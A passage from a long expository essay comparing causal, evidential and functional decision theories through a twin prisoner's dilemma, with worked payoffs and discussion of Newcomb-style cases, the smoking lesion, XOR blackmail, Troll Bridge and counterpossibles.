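| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Almost 1 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |

Alice expects to be much richer if she thinks she is a cooperator, but in every row of the table defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating. An evidential decision theorist compares figures from two different rows, the $900,000 that cooperating is worth to someone sure she will cooperate and the $101,000 that defecting is worth to someone sure she will defect. A causal decision theorist thinks Alice should compare the two acts within one row, because her act can't move her to another.

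Under FDT, the answer depends on why the alien's choice matches Alice's, which the case so far leaves open. If the alien decides by predicting Alice, and predicts correctly 90% of the time, then supposing a different output from her decision function changes what the alien probably does, and she gets the same figures as under EDT. If the match is a coincidence, or has a common cause that doesn't involve her decision function, the alien's choice stays the same under that supposition, and she gets the same figures as under CDT. If she doesn't know which of these is true, she needs a probability that the two choices are linked, and functional decision theorists have yet to agree on how close a match counts as a link.

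So of the three theories, only EDT gives the reader's verdict based on the information the reader supplied. The defender answered that Alice can cooperate if she is confident in Bob's "conditional behaviour". But a 90% chance of matching doesn't establish what Bob *would* do until someone has chosen how to interpret "would".

### Two graphs of the twin dilemma

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the same disagreement in diagrams. An arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first would affect the second. Each player has one node for their decision and another for their policy, the rule that produces the decision. Alice and her twin run identical source code, and the diagrams differ in what counts as intervening on Alice's policy.

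On a physical interpretation, the intervention changes what Alice's copy of the code compiles into but does not affect her twin's copy. The graph then has arrows from the shared source code to both policies, but none from her policy to her twin's. On a logical interpretation, the intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so an arrow runs from her policy to her twin's.

A causal decision theorist intervenes on Alice's decision in the physical graph. This cuts the link between the decision and the policy behind it, so the twin's choice stays the same and Alice defects. An evidential decision theorist conditions on the decision, which is evidence about Alice's policy and therefore about her twin's, so she cooperates whichever graph she uses. A functional decision theorist intervenes on the policy in the logical graph, and this also affects the twin through the graph's extra arrow.

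The diagrams also separate two easily confused features of FDT: it evaluates policies instead of single acts, and it uses logical arrows. MacDermott and colleagues describe a version of CDT that evaluates policies, without updating on what the agent observes, but keeps the physical graph. Its agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction depends causally on her policy, but still defects against her twin. FDT therefore needs the logical arrow to recommend cooperating with the twin, and a causal decision theorist denies that there is any such arrow for Alice to use.

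### What game theorists already leave out

Game theorists ignored implementation long before anyone proposed FDT. They define a strategy as a complete plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation the game could put her in. They assign payoffs to combinations of strategies, regardless of whether a player follows her plan out of calculation, habit or obedience.

Suppose Alice moves first and Bob sees her move. His plan must include a response to each of her two possible moves, so he has four strategies, which are the four response functions from the earlier table. Economists use a similar idea, the reaction function, for a firm that sets its output after seeing a rival's. The firm that moves first needs to know how much the other would produce in response to each quantity, but not who does the other firm's calculations.

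CDT, EDT and FDT give the same advice when moves are visible. If Bob watches Alice through frosted glass, copies what he thinks he saw, and sees correctly 90% of the time whichever act she chooses, then cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000 under all three theories, because Bob's act is an effect of hers. Yudkowsky and Soares state the general condition that the theories agree whenever everything that correlates with the agent's act, apart from the decision function that produced it, does so because the act causes it. The frosted-glass and AlienDT cases differ only in why Bob's act matches Alice's. In both, the match probability is 0.9 and Bob's code is irrelevant.

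When moves are hidden, orthodox game theorists, like causal decision theorists, assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed when a player changes her own. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Fourny (2017) points out that looking for a best reply in this way amounts to giving the opponent a constant response function. Fourny contrasts this with the telepaths of the planet Betazed in *Star Trek*, who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and don't find it a dilemma, because a change in one player's strategy immediately changes the other's.

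Other game theorists have dropped the assumption without supposing that players are telepathic. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, but a firm loses a much larger sum *p* if its rival sues. Each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and believes that news of a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, in which case the rival would sue too. If the rival would otherwise cooperate, suing gains the firm *r* and costs it *p*ε on average, so the firm should not sue if *p*ε > *r*.

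Alice's dilemma has the same structure, with $1,000 for *r* and $1,000,000 for *p*. She should cooperate if the chance of a leak is above 0.001. This is the same threshold derived earlier from the response functions, because a leak with probability ε amounts to a probability of ε on "match" and the rest on "always cooperate".

Halpern and Pass generalise this with a function that gives, for each strategy a player might switch to, the situation that would result. She is rational if she expects no switch to leave her better off. If a switch never changes anyone else's strategy or beliefs, the theory reduces to the orthodox one. *Translucent Players* (2016), which uses the idea to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas, describes it in terms of beliefs. A player has one set of beliefs about the others if she does what she intended, and may have a different set for each alternative.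 The usual definition of a best response is the special case in which all the sets are the same.

None of this requires Alice to cooperate. When players may hold any beliefs about how others would respond, common belief in one another's rationality rules out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is worse than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. The test may then need repeating with the strategies that remain. Cooperating could bring Alice $1,000,000 or nothing, and defecting could bring her $1,001,000 or $1,000, so neither is ruled out. Her choice depends on what she believes about Bob's responses, and Halpern and Pass do not specify those beliefs. Their examples are causal, such as leaks and guilt that shows in a player's pupils, but the mathematics would also apply if Alice believed that Bob computes the same function as she does.

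Halpern and Pass trace the idea of players who respond to each other's strategies back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding work on game theory. In the 1947 edition, von Neumann and Morgenstern suppose that one player has somehow learned the other's strategy, perhaps from earlier games, and add that "the basis for this knowledge does not concern us". Some seventy years later, the defender of LDT similarly allowed Alice to be confident about Bob "for some other reason".

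### What remains new in functional decision theory

Soares would probably accept most of this. In his notes to Carlsmith, he writes that the whole question is how to evaluate the counterfactuals. Critics charge that LDT agents pass up guaranteed payoffs. Soares replies that this charge assumes the causal way of evaluating counterfactuals, and he invites critics to argue instead that logical decision theorists evaluate them wrongly. The same objection applies to a defender of FDT who uses the screening-off argument to show that Alice should cooperate with her twin, because the defender assumes that the twin would respond to her, which a causal decision theorist denies.

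The argument does work against someone who thinks that an LDT agent has to inspect Bob's algorithm or share it. One of the first people to answer the reader had said that Alice's choice depends on which algorithm Bob runs, and it is fair to reply that only his responses matter. But it would be just as fair to say this to a causal decision theorist who wanted to read Bob's code after learning that he always defects.

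FDT's defenders say it is new because Alice supposes a different output from her function, not just a different act. She can then treat her twin's act as varying with hers, which a causal decision theorist won't do, without treating every correlation as something she can use. The proposal is substantial, and nothing in the common form rules it out.

FDT is also unfinished. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator for supposing that a logical sentence is true and revising the agent's other beliefs to fit, but they didn't know how to define one. Instead, they require the agent to start with a graph of everything that depends on the output of her decision function. They describe working out such a graph from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

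MacDermott and colleagues agree, and compare how an agent could learn what she needs to know to apply each theory. For EDT, she can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they choose and what they get. For CDT, an experimenter could assign acts to such agents at random, provided no predictor could foresee the assignment. For FDT, nobody can yet say how she would learn it, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues suspect that an evidential theory that evaluates policies would serve nearly as well as FDT.

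In the AlienDT case, Alice can't use FDT until someone decides whether to draw an arrow from her function to the alien's choice. She can't decide this from the alien's response function, because under FDT the arrow helps determine whether that function is "match" or a constant.

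## The evidential position: use ordinary conditional probabilities

Evidential decision theorists think Alice can decide what to do without knowing where any arrows go. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, describes the theory as advice to think about what decisions reveal instead of what they cause. On this view, when Alice asks how Bob would behave if she cooperated, she is asking how likely he is to cooperate given that she does. She needs two numbers:

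*g* = P(Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates)

*h* = P(Bob cooperates | Alice defects)

Cooperating is worth 1,000,000*g* to her and defecting is worth 1,000,000*h* + 1,000, so she should cooperate exactly when *g* − *h* is greater than 0.001. The response functions gave the same threshold. For AlienDT the difference is 0.8, and she doesn't need to know what produces it.

Some people who favour this reading also accept most of FDT. One of them wrote *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, which contrasts logi-causalist counterfactuals with logical conditional probability. The essay argues that a theory like FDT needs conditional probabilities to recommend cooperating with opponents who are similar to the agent but not exact copies of her.

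### Two versions of an updateless theory

The essay starts from updateless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy, and she evaluates policies with the probabilities she had before she observed anything about her situation. Write π for a policy and *s* for her situation. In the counterfactual version, UCDT, she chooses the π that maximises

Σ P(UCDT(*s*) = π □→ *o*) × U(*o*)

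In the evidential version, UEDT, she chooses the π that maximises

Σ P(*o* | UEDT(*s*) = π) × U(*o*)

Under either version, the agent supposes something about the output of her decision theory as well as about her act. The essay treats UCDT as the standard formulation and FDT, as its founding papers present it, as a theory of that kind.

The two versions give the same answer for exact copies. If Alice and Bob both follow the theory perfectly, a graph of their situation has a single node for the theory's output, with an arrow to each player's act. Whether Alice intervenes on that node or conditions on it, the two acts change together, and she cooperates.

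### Two approximations of one ideal

Real agents can't follow an updateless theory exactly, because the calculations are too long. Alice might sample some of the possible outcomes instead of adding them all up, and use rules of thumb for plans she can't work through. Bob probably takes different shortcuts. The essay treats a decision theory as a table that pairs every situation with an act. If the shortcuts lead Alice and Bob to different acts in even one situation, they are following different tables, and each table needs its own node.

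The new graph has the ideal theory at the top. One arrow runs from it to Alice's approximation and another to Bob's, because each player is trying to do what the ideal theory recommends. An arrow then runs from each approximation to that player's act.

If Alice intervenes on the output of her own approximation, only her act changes, because no arrow leads from her approximation to the ideal or to Bob's approximation. Bob's act is the same whichever output she supposes, so defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating. Under UCDT she therefore defects against a near-copy for much the same reason that a causal decision theorist defects against an exact copy.

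Evidence can pass along an arrow in either direction. If Alice learns that her approximation returned "cooperate", she has reason to think that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and therefore that Bob's approximation returned "cooperate" too. The graph has the same shape as the one in the barometer example, with the ideal theory in place of air pressure.

Under UEDT, Alice needs little similarity to Bob to favour cooperating. Suppose she thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, and that each approximation returns the ideal theory's answer 90% of the time, independently of the other. The approximations agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so Bob matches her with probability 0.82 whichever act she considers. Her expected payoff is $820,000 if she cooperates and $181,000 if she defects. If each approximation were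 right only 52% of the time, Bob would match her with probability 0.5008, and her expected payoff would still be $600 higher if she cooperated.

The essay's author concludes that logical causation is "brittle" because any slight difference between two algorithms can break it, while a correlation weakens gradually as the agents become less alike. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* similarly points out that an FDT agent considers interventions only on what FDT recommends to agents with exactly her prior beliefs, her graph and her history of observations. Soares and Levinstein have the FDT agent reason that her twin is running "(a close approximation of)" her algorithm, but the essay's author found no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough. Soares and Levinstein knew of this gap, yet they present cooperation with the near-copy as something FDT already delivers,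 when FDT doesn't deliver it without a theory of similarity between algorithms.

### Could two approximations share a node?

A defender of UCDT could say that Alice and Bob might happen to use the same approximation. The essay's author thinks this is too unlikely to matter, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and even the slightest difference makes two approximations distinct. With the payoffs used here, though, Alice needs only a little over a one-in-a-thousand chance of a match for it to matter.

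A better objection is that Alice and Bob might share part of a procedure. The prisoner's dilemma is an easy problem, so perhaps both players follow the ideal theory exactly for easy problems and approximate it only for hard ones. They would then share a node for easy problems, and Alice's intervention on it would also affect Bob's choice. The essay's author replies that both would have to draw the line between easy and hard in the same place, which is unlikely if one has more computing power. Giving each situation its own node would avoid this problem, but the author doubts that a continuous range of situations divides naturally that way, or that agents who need shortcuts could see all the situations in detail.

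This seems to me the weakest of the replies, because Alice has only one game to play and doesn't need to divide up every situation. Soares's stag hunt shows how two quite different people might do the same short calculation about one game. The reply is stronger for the complicated decisions the author mostly has in mind, where hardly anyone is close to certain to follow the ideal.

The author accepts that there may also be natural focal points, ways of approximating a theory that stand out so clearly that agents settle on them without communicating, but argues that these would help UEDT more than UCDT. Under UEDT, any convergence helps because it raises the correlation between the players, while under UCDT they would have to converge on exactly the same method. An agent with more computing power would then have to give up some accuracy to use the same method as a weaker one.

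The author concedes more about agents that don't start from an ideal. Two developers might each give their AI system a few simple principles, and the systems might then grow more sophisticated. Small initial differences or later accidents could leave the systems only weakly correlated by the time they meet, so they might defect even under UEDT. The author replies that this doesn't help UCDT, since the systems may not even derive from a common ideal.

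Another proposal for restoring cooperation under UCDT is for each player to imagine that she *is* the ideal theory. Alice knows that Bob's approximation is downstream of the ideal, so she imagines that she controls it. But Bob imagines the same thing about himself. If Alice expects him to cooperate because he thinks he is the ideal playing against the ideal, she can exploit him by defecting. He can reason the same way about her, so both defect.

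A commenter on the essay objected that its whole approach takes the rules about logical nodes too seriously. People add such nodes to a causal model because they help predict what happens when someone decides, and different agents may reasonably draw them differently. Alice could then use one node for herself and a near-copy. This would repair UCDT, but she would need some way to tell when two algorithms are close enough to share a node. If she judges this by how well their outputs correlate, she is already relying on the evidence that UEDT uses.

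The essay doesn't claim to have shown that UEDT is the correct theory, and it denies that UEDT could beat UCDT by any neutral measure of success. It assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent. Lewis, who would defect against any opponent, however similar, could accept every step of the argument about approximations.

### Choosing a theory and choosing what an agent is

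The essay takes a classification of decision theories from Garrabrant's contribution to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Garrabrant classifies a theory by whether the agent evaluates her options with conditional probabilities or counterfactuals, whether she uses everything she has observed or is updateless, and whether she thinks of herself as a physical object or an algorithm. These three distinctions give eight combinations.

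| | Physical object, updates | Physical object, updateless | Algorithm, updates | Algorithm, updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counterfactuals** | CDT | Updateless CDT | Timeless decision theory | UCDT, or FDT as its papers present it |
| **Conditional probabilities** | EDT | Updateless EDT | Evidential version of timeless decision theory | UEDT |

FDT and UEDT differ in only one of the three answers, and MIRI's researchers did not all regard that answer as part of FDT. Bensinger recalls that they meant FDT to leave open the choice between counterfactuals and conditionals, and used counterfactuals in the paper because they thought philosophers would find that version easier to follow. *Operationalizing FDT*, a later attempt to define FDT's *do* operator for logic, shows how close the two are. In one version of the operator, the agent forgets what she has observed downstream of her decision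 and cuts the arrows leading into that decision. If she forgets those observations but doesn't cut the arrows, the result is a form of EDT.

Garrabrant leans towards the evidential side. He calls EDT "obviously philosophically correct" for an ideal reasoner, and considers CDT an uglier theory that gives the same answers under ideal conditions. But he adds that no real agent is ideal, and that CDT may work better for flawed agents.

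A companion essay from the same month uses the grid to argue that comparing FDT directly with CDT makes little sense. The two theories disagree about the twin dilemma only because CDT treats Alice as a physical object and FDT treats her as an algorithm. If she is an algorithm and Bob runs the same one, they are a single agent for the purposes of the decision. The essay likens this to a disagreement between two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which beings are conscious.

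The companion essay illustrates the point with an invented "genetic decision theory", which identifies an agent with her genes. Alice and her identical twin then count as the same agent, so when Alice supposes that she cooperates, she also supposes that her twin does. The theory therefore recommends cooperating and, on its own terms, earns her $1,000,000 where CDT would earn her $1,000. Nobody would adopt the theory for that reason, and the essay concludes that a high payoff in the twin dilemma is no reason to identify agents with algorithms either.

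Readers replied that genetic decision theory fails in practice because identical twins often choose differently. A genetic decision theorist whose twin follows CDT, for example, will cooperate and get nothing. The essay's author agreed that the theory rests on a bad account of what an agent is, and said it was meant to show that people should judge such accounts directly, for example by the accuracy of their predictions, rather than by payoffs that already assume them.

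I think the readers are right that payoffs can expose a bad account, if we count what the agents actually receive. But neither payoffs nor predictive accuracy settles the dispute over an exact copy. A causal decision theorist can predict as confidently as anyone that the copy will match her choice, and agree that pairs of cooperators leave with more money. She denies only that she controls the copy's choice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) quotes several people who suspect that the two sides are answering different questions. One of them, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, attributes much of academic philosophers' lack of interest in theories like FDT to a disagreement about what decision theory is for.

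### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Critics of EDT have long argued that using conditional probabilities leads to bad decisions when a correlation comes from a common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and separately gives them cancer, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99% of people with the lesion develop cancer and only 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

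Suppose also that 90% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of non-smokers do. The chance of escaping cancer is then 10.8% given that the agent smokes and 89.2% given that she doesn't. If she simply plugs these figures into EDT's formula, smoking is worth $109,000 and abstaining is worth $892,000, so she abstains, even though abstaining does nothing to protect her. She smokes under CDT and FDT, because neither her act nor the output of her decision function affects the lesion.

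Evidential decision theorists usually answer with the "tickle defence". Wolfgang Schwarz discusses it in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a commentary on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and reports that Ahmed endorses it. The defence begins by asking how the lesion makes people smoke. The natural answer is that it gives them a desire to, and the agent can notice that desire (the "tickle") before she decides. Once she knows that she wants to smoke, actually smoking tells her nothing more about the lesion:

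P(lesion | smokes and wants to) = P(lesion | wants to)

Her desire screens off her act from the lesion. Her chance of cancer is now the same whether or not she smokes, so she smokes and gains $1,000. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a more general version, in which the agent needs no particular feeling as long as she knows her own beliefs and desires, and the common cause can influence her choice only through them. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* places this defence among the moderate responses to such problems, because it answers the critics without revising evidential theory.

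The defence fails if the agent doesn't know her own mind well enough. The essay on approximations holds that in such cases she isn't really choosing and either smokes or doesn't. In the discussion of *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, one participant similarly argues that if the lesion interferes with her reasoning, the question of what she should do has no clear meaning. This seems too strong, because a lesion might bias her deliberation slightly without her noticing and without taking it over. She would still be choosing, and her choice would still be some evidence of the lesion.

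In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that introspection can break the correlation between an agent's act and the state of the world if deliberation takes the right form, and presents this as a modest claim. The argument models deliberation as a process that takes time. Other philosophers had used such models to argue that introspection can't break the correlation. *Is EDT correct?* asks whether EDT makes any wrong decisions once the tickle defence is in place, and reports trouble constructing a case where logical versions of EDT and CDT recommend different acts.

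### XOR blackmail

Soares and Levinstein chose a different case because they wanted one that the tickle defence couldn't answer. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A highly accurate and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. ("XOR" means "exactly one of two".) She receives the letter, which explains all of this.

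Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she does. Under ordinary EDT, paying therefore costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000, so she pays. Under CDT she refuses, since paying a stranger doesn't remove termites. EDT still tells her to pay if she knows her own desires, because the letter links termites to what she does rather than what she wants.

An agent who follows updateless evidential decision theory (UEDT) chooses differently, because she compares policies before any letter arrives. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. At that stage neither policy is evidence about termites, so they cost her $10,000 on average whether her policy is to pay or to refuse. If it is to pay, she will also get the letter whenever her house is sound, and the payments will add $990 on average. If it is to refuse, she will get the letter only when she has termites,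 and will pay nothing in response. She therefore refuses. The case counts against updating on the letter before choosing, but not against using conditional probabilities.

### Troll Bridge

Updatelessness doesn't help with a more abstract problem, which *Troll Bridge* sets out and credits mainly to the researcher Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if she crosses for a stupid reason. Crossing safely is worth 10 to her, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

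An EDT agent can't calculate the value of crossing if she gives it probability zero, so her program includes an emergency rule that makes her cross if she is certain she won't. Crossing because of this rule is the stupid reason, and the troll blows up the bridge only in that case. She is also certain of anything she can prove. As long as her logic is consistent, the rule is never triggered, and she could cross safely.

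She nevertheless stays put. Suppose she could prove that crossing leads to −10. She would then value crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so she could cross only through the emergency rule. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would lead to −10. She has shown that if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement is true if it is provable can also prove the statement itself. She can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10.

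The agent refuses to cross however small she thinks the risk is, and would refuse even if the explosion left her only a millionth of a unit worse off. As in the smoking lesion problem, she avoids an act because it would indicate a defect in her, but here the defect is in her logic.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If she crossed, she would have to have proved her own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do, so she should not cross. The reply was that she should reason like a chess player, who works out where a move leads before calling it insane. Otherwise she may reject a good move only because she has already assumed that she would have to be insane to make it.

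Demski favours evidential answers but takes the problem seriously. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal her conditional ones, because otherwise someone could offer her a "Dutch book", a set of bets that she would accept but that together are sure to lose her money. He also accepts that calculating counterfactuals *from* conditionals gives the wrong answer at the bridge. He proposes keeping the two separate but having them agree in every situation that really arises. They could differ within the imagined situation where the agent has proved that crossing is bad, so she might cross anyway. The argument would then fail, and she would have no proof that crossing is bad. Demski says he hasn't yet constructed such a theory. If he succeeds, conditional probabilities will still give the right values for Alice's acts, but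 she won't be able to rely on calculating them in the ordinary way.

### What Alice knows about herself

The tickle defence helps EDT with the smoking lesion, but it can also remove Alice's reason to cooperate with Bob. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT with the defence smokes and also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. To see why, suppose that in the case of the two approximations, each right 90% of the time, Alice works out what the ideal theory recommends before she acts.

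| What Alice knows about the ideal theory | Chance Bob cooperates if she cooperates | Chance Bob cooperates if she defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.82 | 0.18 | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| **It recommends cooperating** | 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| **It recommends defecting** | 0.1 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

While Alice doesn't know the ideal's answer, her own choice is evidence about it and so about Bob's choice. Once she knows the answer, her choice is evidence only about whether her own approximation made a mistake, which has no bearing on whether Bob's did. The ideal's answer screens off her act from his, so she defects. This is why the essay's author predicts cooperation under UEDT only if there is "no screening off".

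Information about Bob can have the same effect. If Alice ran his code and learned that he would cooperate, *g* and *h* would both be 1, and she would defect. So under EDT, until Alice knows Bob's response function, his code can greatly affect what she should do.

Some correlations remain even when Alice knows herself better. If Bob is an exact copy, he defects whenever she does, whatever she has learned about her own inclinations. In the exchange with Carlsmith and Beckstead, Demski proposes a general test for predictors, which is whether the predictor knows the agent's choice better than she does. If so, her act remains evidence about the prediction, and under EDT she will learn to take one box. If she can predict herself at least as well as the predictor can, her self-knowledge screens off the prediction, and she will learn to take both boxes.

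An evidential decision theorist could also ask Alice to set some of her knowledge aside. Demski says that when he estimates how strongly his decision correlates with other people's, he also considers how the correlation would change if he forgot some of what he knows. He says it usually increases a lot. Under UEDT, Alice would judge her policy as if she didn't yet know the ideal's answer, and cooperate. But she worked out that answer by reasoning, and she can't set aside all the results of her reasoning and still decide. Demski regards the choice of how much to forget as a basic problem for updateless theories, and calls his own practice ad hoc.

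A causal decision theorist would tell Alice not to forget anything. Defecting is worth $1,000 more in both rows where she knows what the ideal recommends, and one of those rows applies to her even if she doesn't know which.

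## The causal position: the other agent's choice is already settled

In the defender's story about swapping code, Bob's program takes Alice's source code as input and does whatever she does. A causal decision theorist objects to the step from her code to her act. Alice's code existed before she began to deliberate, and so did Bob's. Write *g* for the function that Bob's code computes and *s* for the text of Alice's code. Bob's act is then

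B = *g*(*s*)

and Alice's act doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose that *g*(*s*) is "cooperate". How would Bob behave if Alice cooperated? He would cooperate. How would he behave if she defected? He would still cooperate, because *g* and *s* would be the same as they are now. He will do what he was going to do anyway, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting.

Before she chose, Alice verified that Bob does whatever the code he receives would do, so he cooperates with opponents whose code cooperates and defects against opponents whose code defects. This describes how Bob treats different opponents, whereas "Match", in the table of response functions, describes how he would treat different acts by the same opponent. Bob could match a hundred opponents and still be unable to respond to anything an opponent did after he received their code.

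The second and third steps of the argument that only behaviour matters both need Bob's input to change with Alice's choice. The second step writes Bob's act as R(A), his response to her act. If his input is her code, R is constant, with R(cooperate) and R(defect) both equal to *g*(*s*). In the third step, someone who knows A and R works out B. This is easy for the act Alice will actually perform. For the other act, they would have to know what Bob does when he runs *s* and it returns something that it doesn't return, and *g* is not defined for that case. The argument is still valid if R is constant, but Alice should then defect. When Bob watches her through frosted glass, his input does change with her act, and a causal decision theorist cooperates with him.

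### Four things that "if I defected" could change

Whether Bob responds to Alice depends on what she changes when she imagines defecting. In one version of the game, Bob received a copy of her code an hour beforehand, ran it on the game, and will do what it returned, which was "cooperate". If Alice cooperates too, she gets $1,000,000. She now asks what would happen if she defected.

| What changes | What stays the same | What Bob does | What Alice gets |
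|---|---|---|---|
| **The act:** her hand presses "defect" | Her code, and what Bob's copy of it returned | Cooperates | $1,001,000 |
| **The policy:** the rule she now follows becomes "defect in this game" | The copy that Bob received an hour ago | Cooperates | $1,001,000 |
| **The output:** the same code returns "defect" wherever it runs | The text of the code | Defects | $1,000 |
| **The program:** she has different code, which returns "defect" | Bob's practice of running whatever code his opponent has | Defects | $1,000 |

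CDT in its usual form varies only the act. A causal decision theorist who evaluates policies also has to ask when Bob received his copy of Alice's code. If he had received it after Alice changed her policy to defection, he would defect. CDT's advice therefore depends on whether Alice chooses before or after Bob receives the code. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction. Similarly, Alice would gladly rewrite her code to cooperate before Bob received it, but would want to defect afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should endorse its own use. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

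FDT holds the agent's program fixed and supposes that its output is different. The online essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* objects that nobody has a good account of what a logically incoherent world would be like, and that anyone who reasons about one for long enough will reach a contradiction. One of its alternatives is to suppose that the program is different. Alice would then reason that if she defects, her code must have been code that defects.

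We can suppose that an agent had different code, but we then have to suppose a different past too. In the discussion of *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, its author accepts that if Alice had different code, a programmer must have written something different, and that this difference must eventually trace back to different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events. One commenter worried about how strange such worlds might be. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, she has to imagine having code that goes right despite everything she has learned. The most likely world containing such code might be one where going right usually yields 100, and she might then go right because of a reward that her own world doesn't offer. The author replied that it is even harder to imagine the code of a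 perfect maximiser going right, and expected the proposal to have a lot in common with EDT.

### Counterpossibles

If Alice's decision function F returns "cooperate" in situation *x*, it must do so, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. "If F returned 'defect' at *x*, Bob would defect" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

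Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that supposition may be a contradiction. FDT agents also need to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular prediction would change if their algorithm had a different output. But the comparison with mathematicians fits Alice only while she doesn't know what F returns. Once she has worked out that it returns "cooperate", supposing that it returns something else is like supposing that a proved theorem is false. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to be able to do this too, and say we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false.

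Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a variant, FDT′, that might avoid impossible suppositions. An FDT′ agent works out how well she would do with each of a list of decision functions, then does what the best one would do. They reject FDT′ because of Newcomb's predictor, who has studied *d*, the function the agent really uses. If she imagines having another function *f* while the predictor still predicts *d*, the prediction doesn't vary with her imagined choice, so she loses her reason to one-box. To restore the connection, she has to imagine that the predictor predicts as if *d* behaved like *f*, which brings back the impossible supposition.

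This rejection seems too quick. The agent could imagine that she had *f* and that the predictor had therefore studied *f*, and nothing about that is impossible. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* makes a proposal along these lines. It distinguishes two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm". On the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to the algorithm she actually uses, even when she is describing an imagined situation. On the *de dicto* reading, it refers to whichever algorithm she uses in the imagined situation, much as "the tallest person in the room" refers to different people in different rooms. She could have had another algorithm, so on the *de dicto* reading "my algorithm returns 'defect'" is an ordinary claim that might have been true.

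Kocurek is a causal decision theorist but grants FDT its verdicts for the sake of argument. Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading is enough to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. It also recommends staying put in Death in Damascus, where a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo but Death has already predicted where he will be.

None of these cases involves a twin. If Alice had had a different algorithm, a Bob who reads her code would have read different code, but a Bob who happens to run the same algorithm in another room might have kept his. Alice would need a further reason to conclude that his would have been different too, such as a designer who gives both of them the same program. The *de dicto* reading therefore supports cooperating with the Bob in the defender's story better than it supports cooperating with agents on the far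 side of the universe who happen to run the same algorithm, whom FDT was also supposed to cover.

Given some modest assumptions, the two readings are equivalent for an agent who is certain that she would have the same algorithm whatever it returned. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. Few people meet it, because few people know which algorithm they use. Artificial agents that can read their own source code might meet it, and Kocurek notes that the developers of FDT had such agents in mind. Alice may be such an agent, since she has just swapped code with Bob. If she meets the condition, she can't avoid counterpossibles by using the *de dicto* reading.

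### Schwarz's alternative supposition

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* is an edited version of his referee report for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He doesn't see why an agent should have to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, and they need not follow FDT.

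One of Schwarz's cases shows how much the choice of supposition can matter. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, his father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children and be miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his position has none and lives better. If the man supposed only that he himself was the kind of agent who has no children, his father's choice could stay the same.

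Schwarz has three worries about supposing that a mathematical function returned something else:

- Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, and they accept whatever follows from the supposition, including contradictions. If Alice reasons this way, everything follows from "F returns 'defect'", including that Bob defects, that Bob cooperates and that her box contains a round square.
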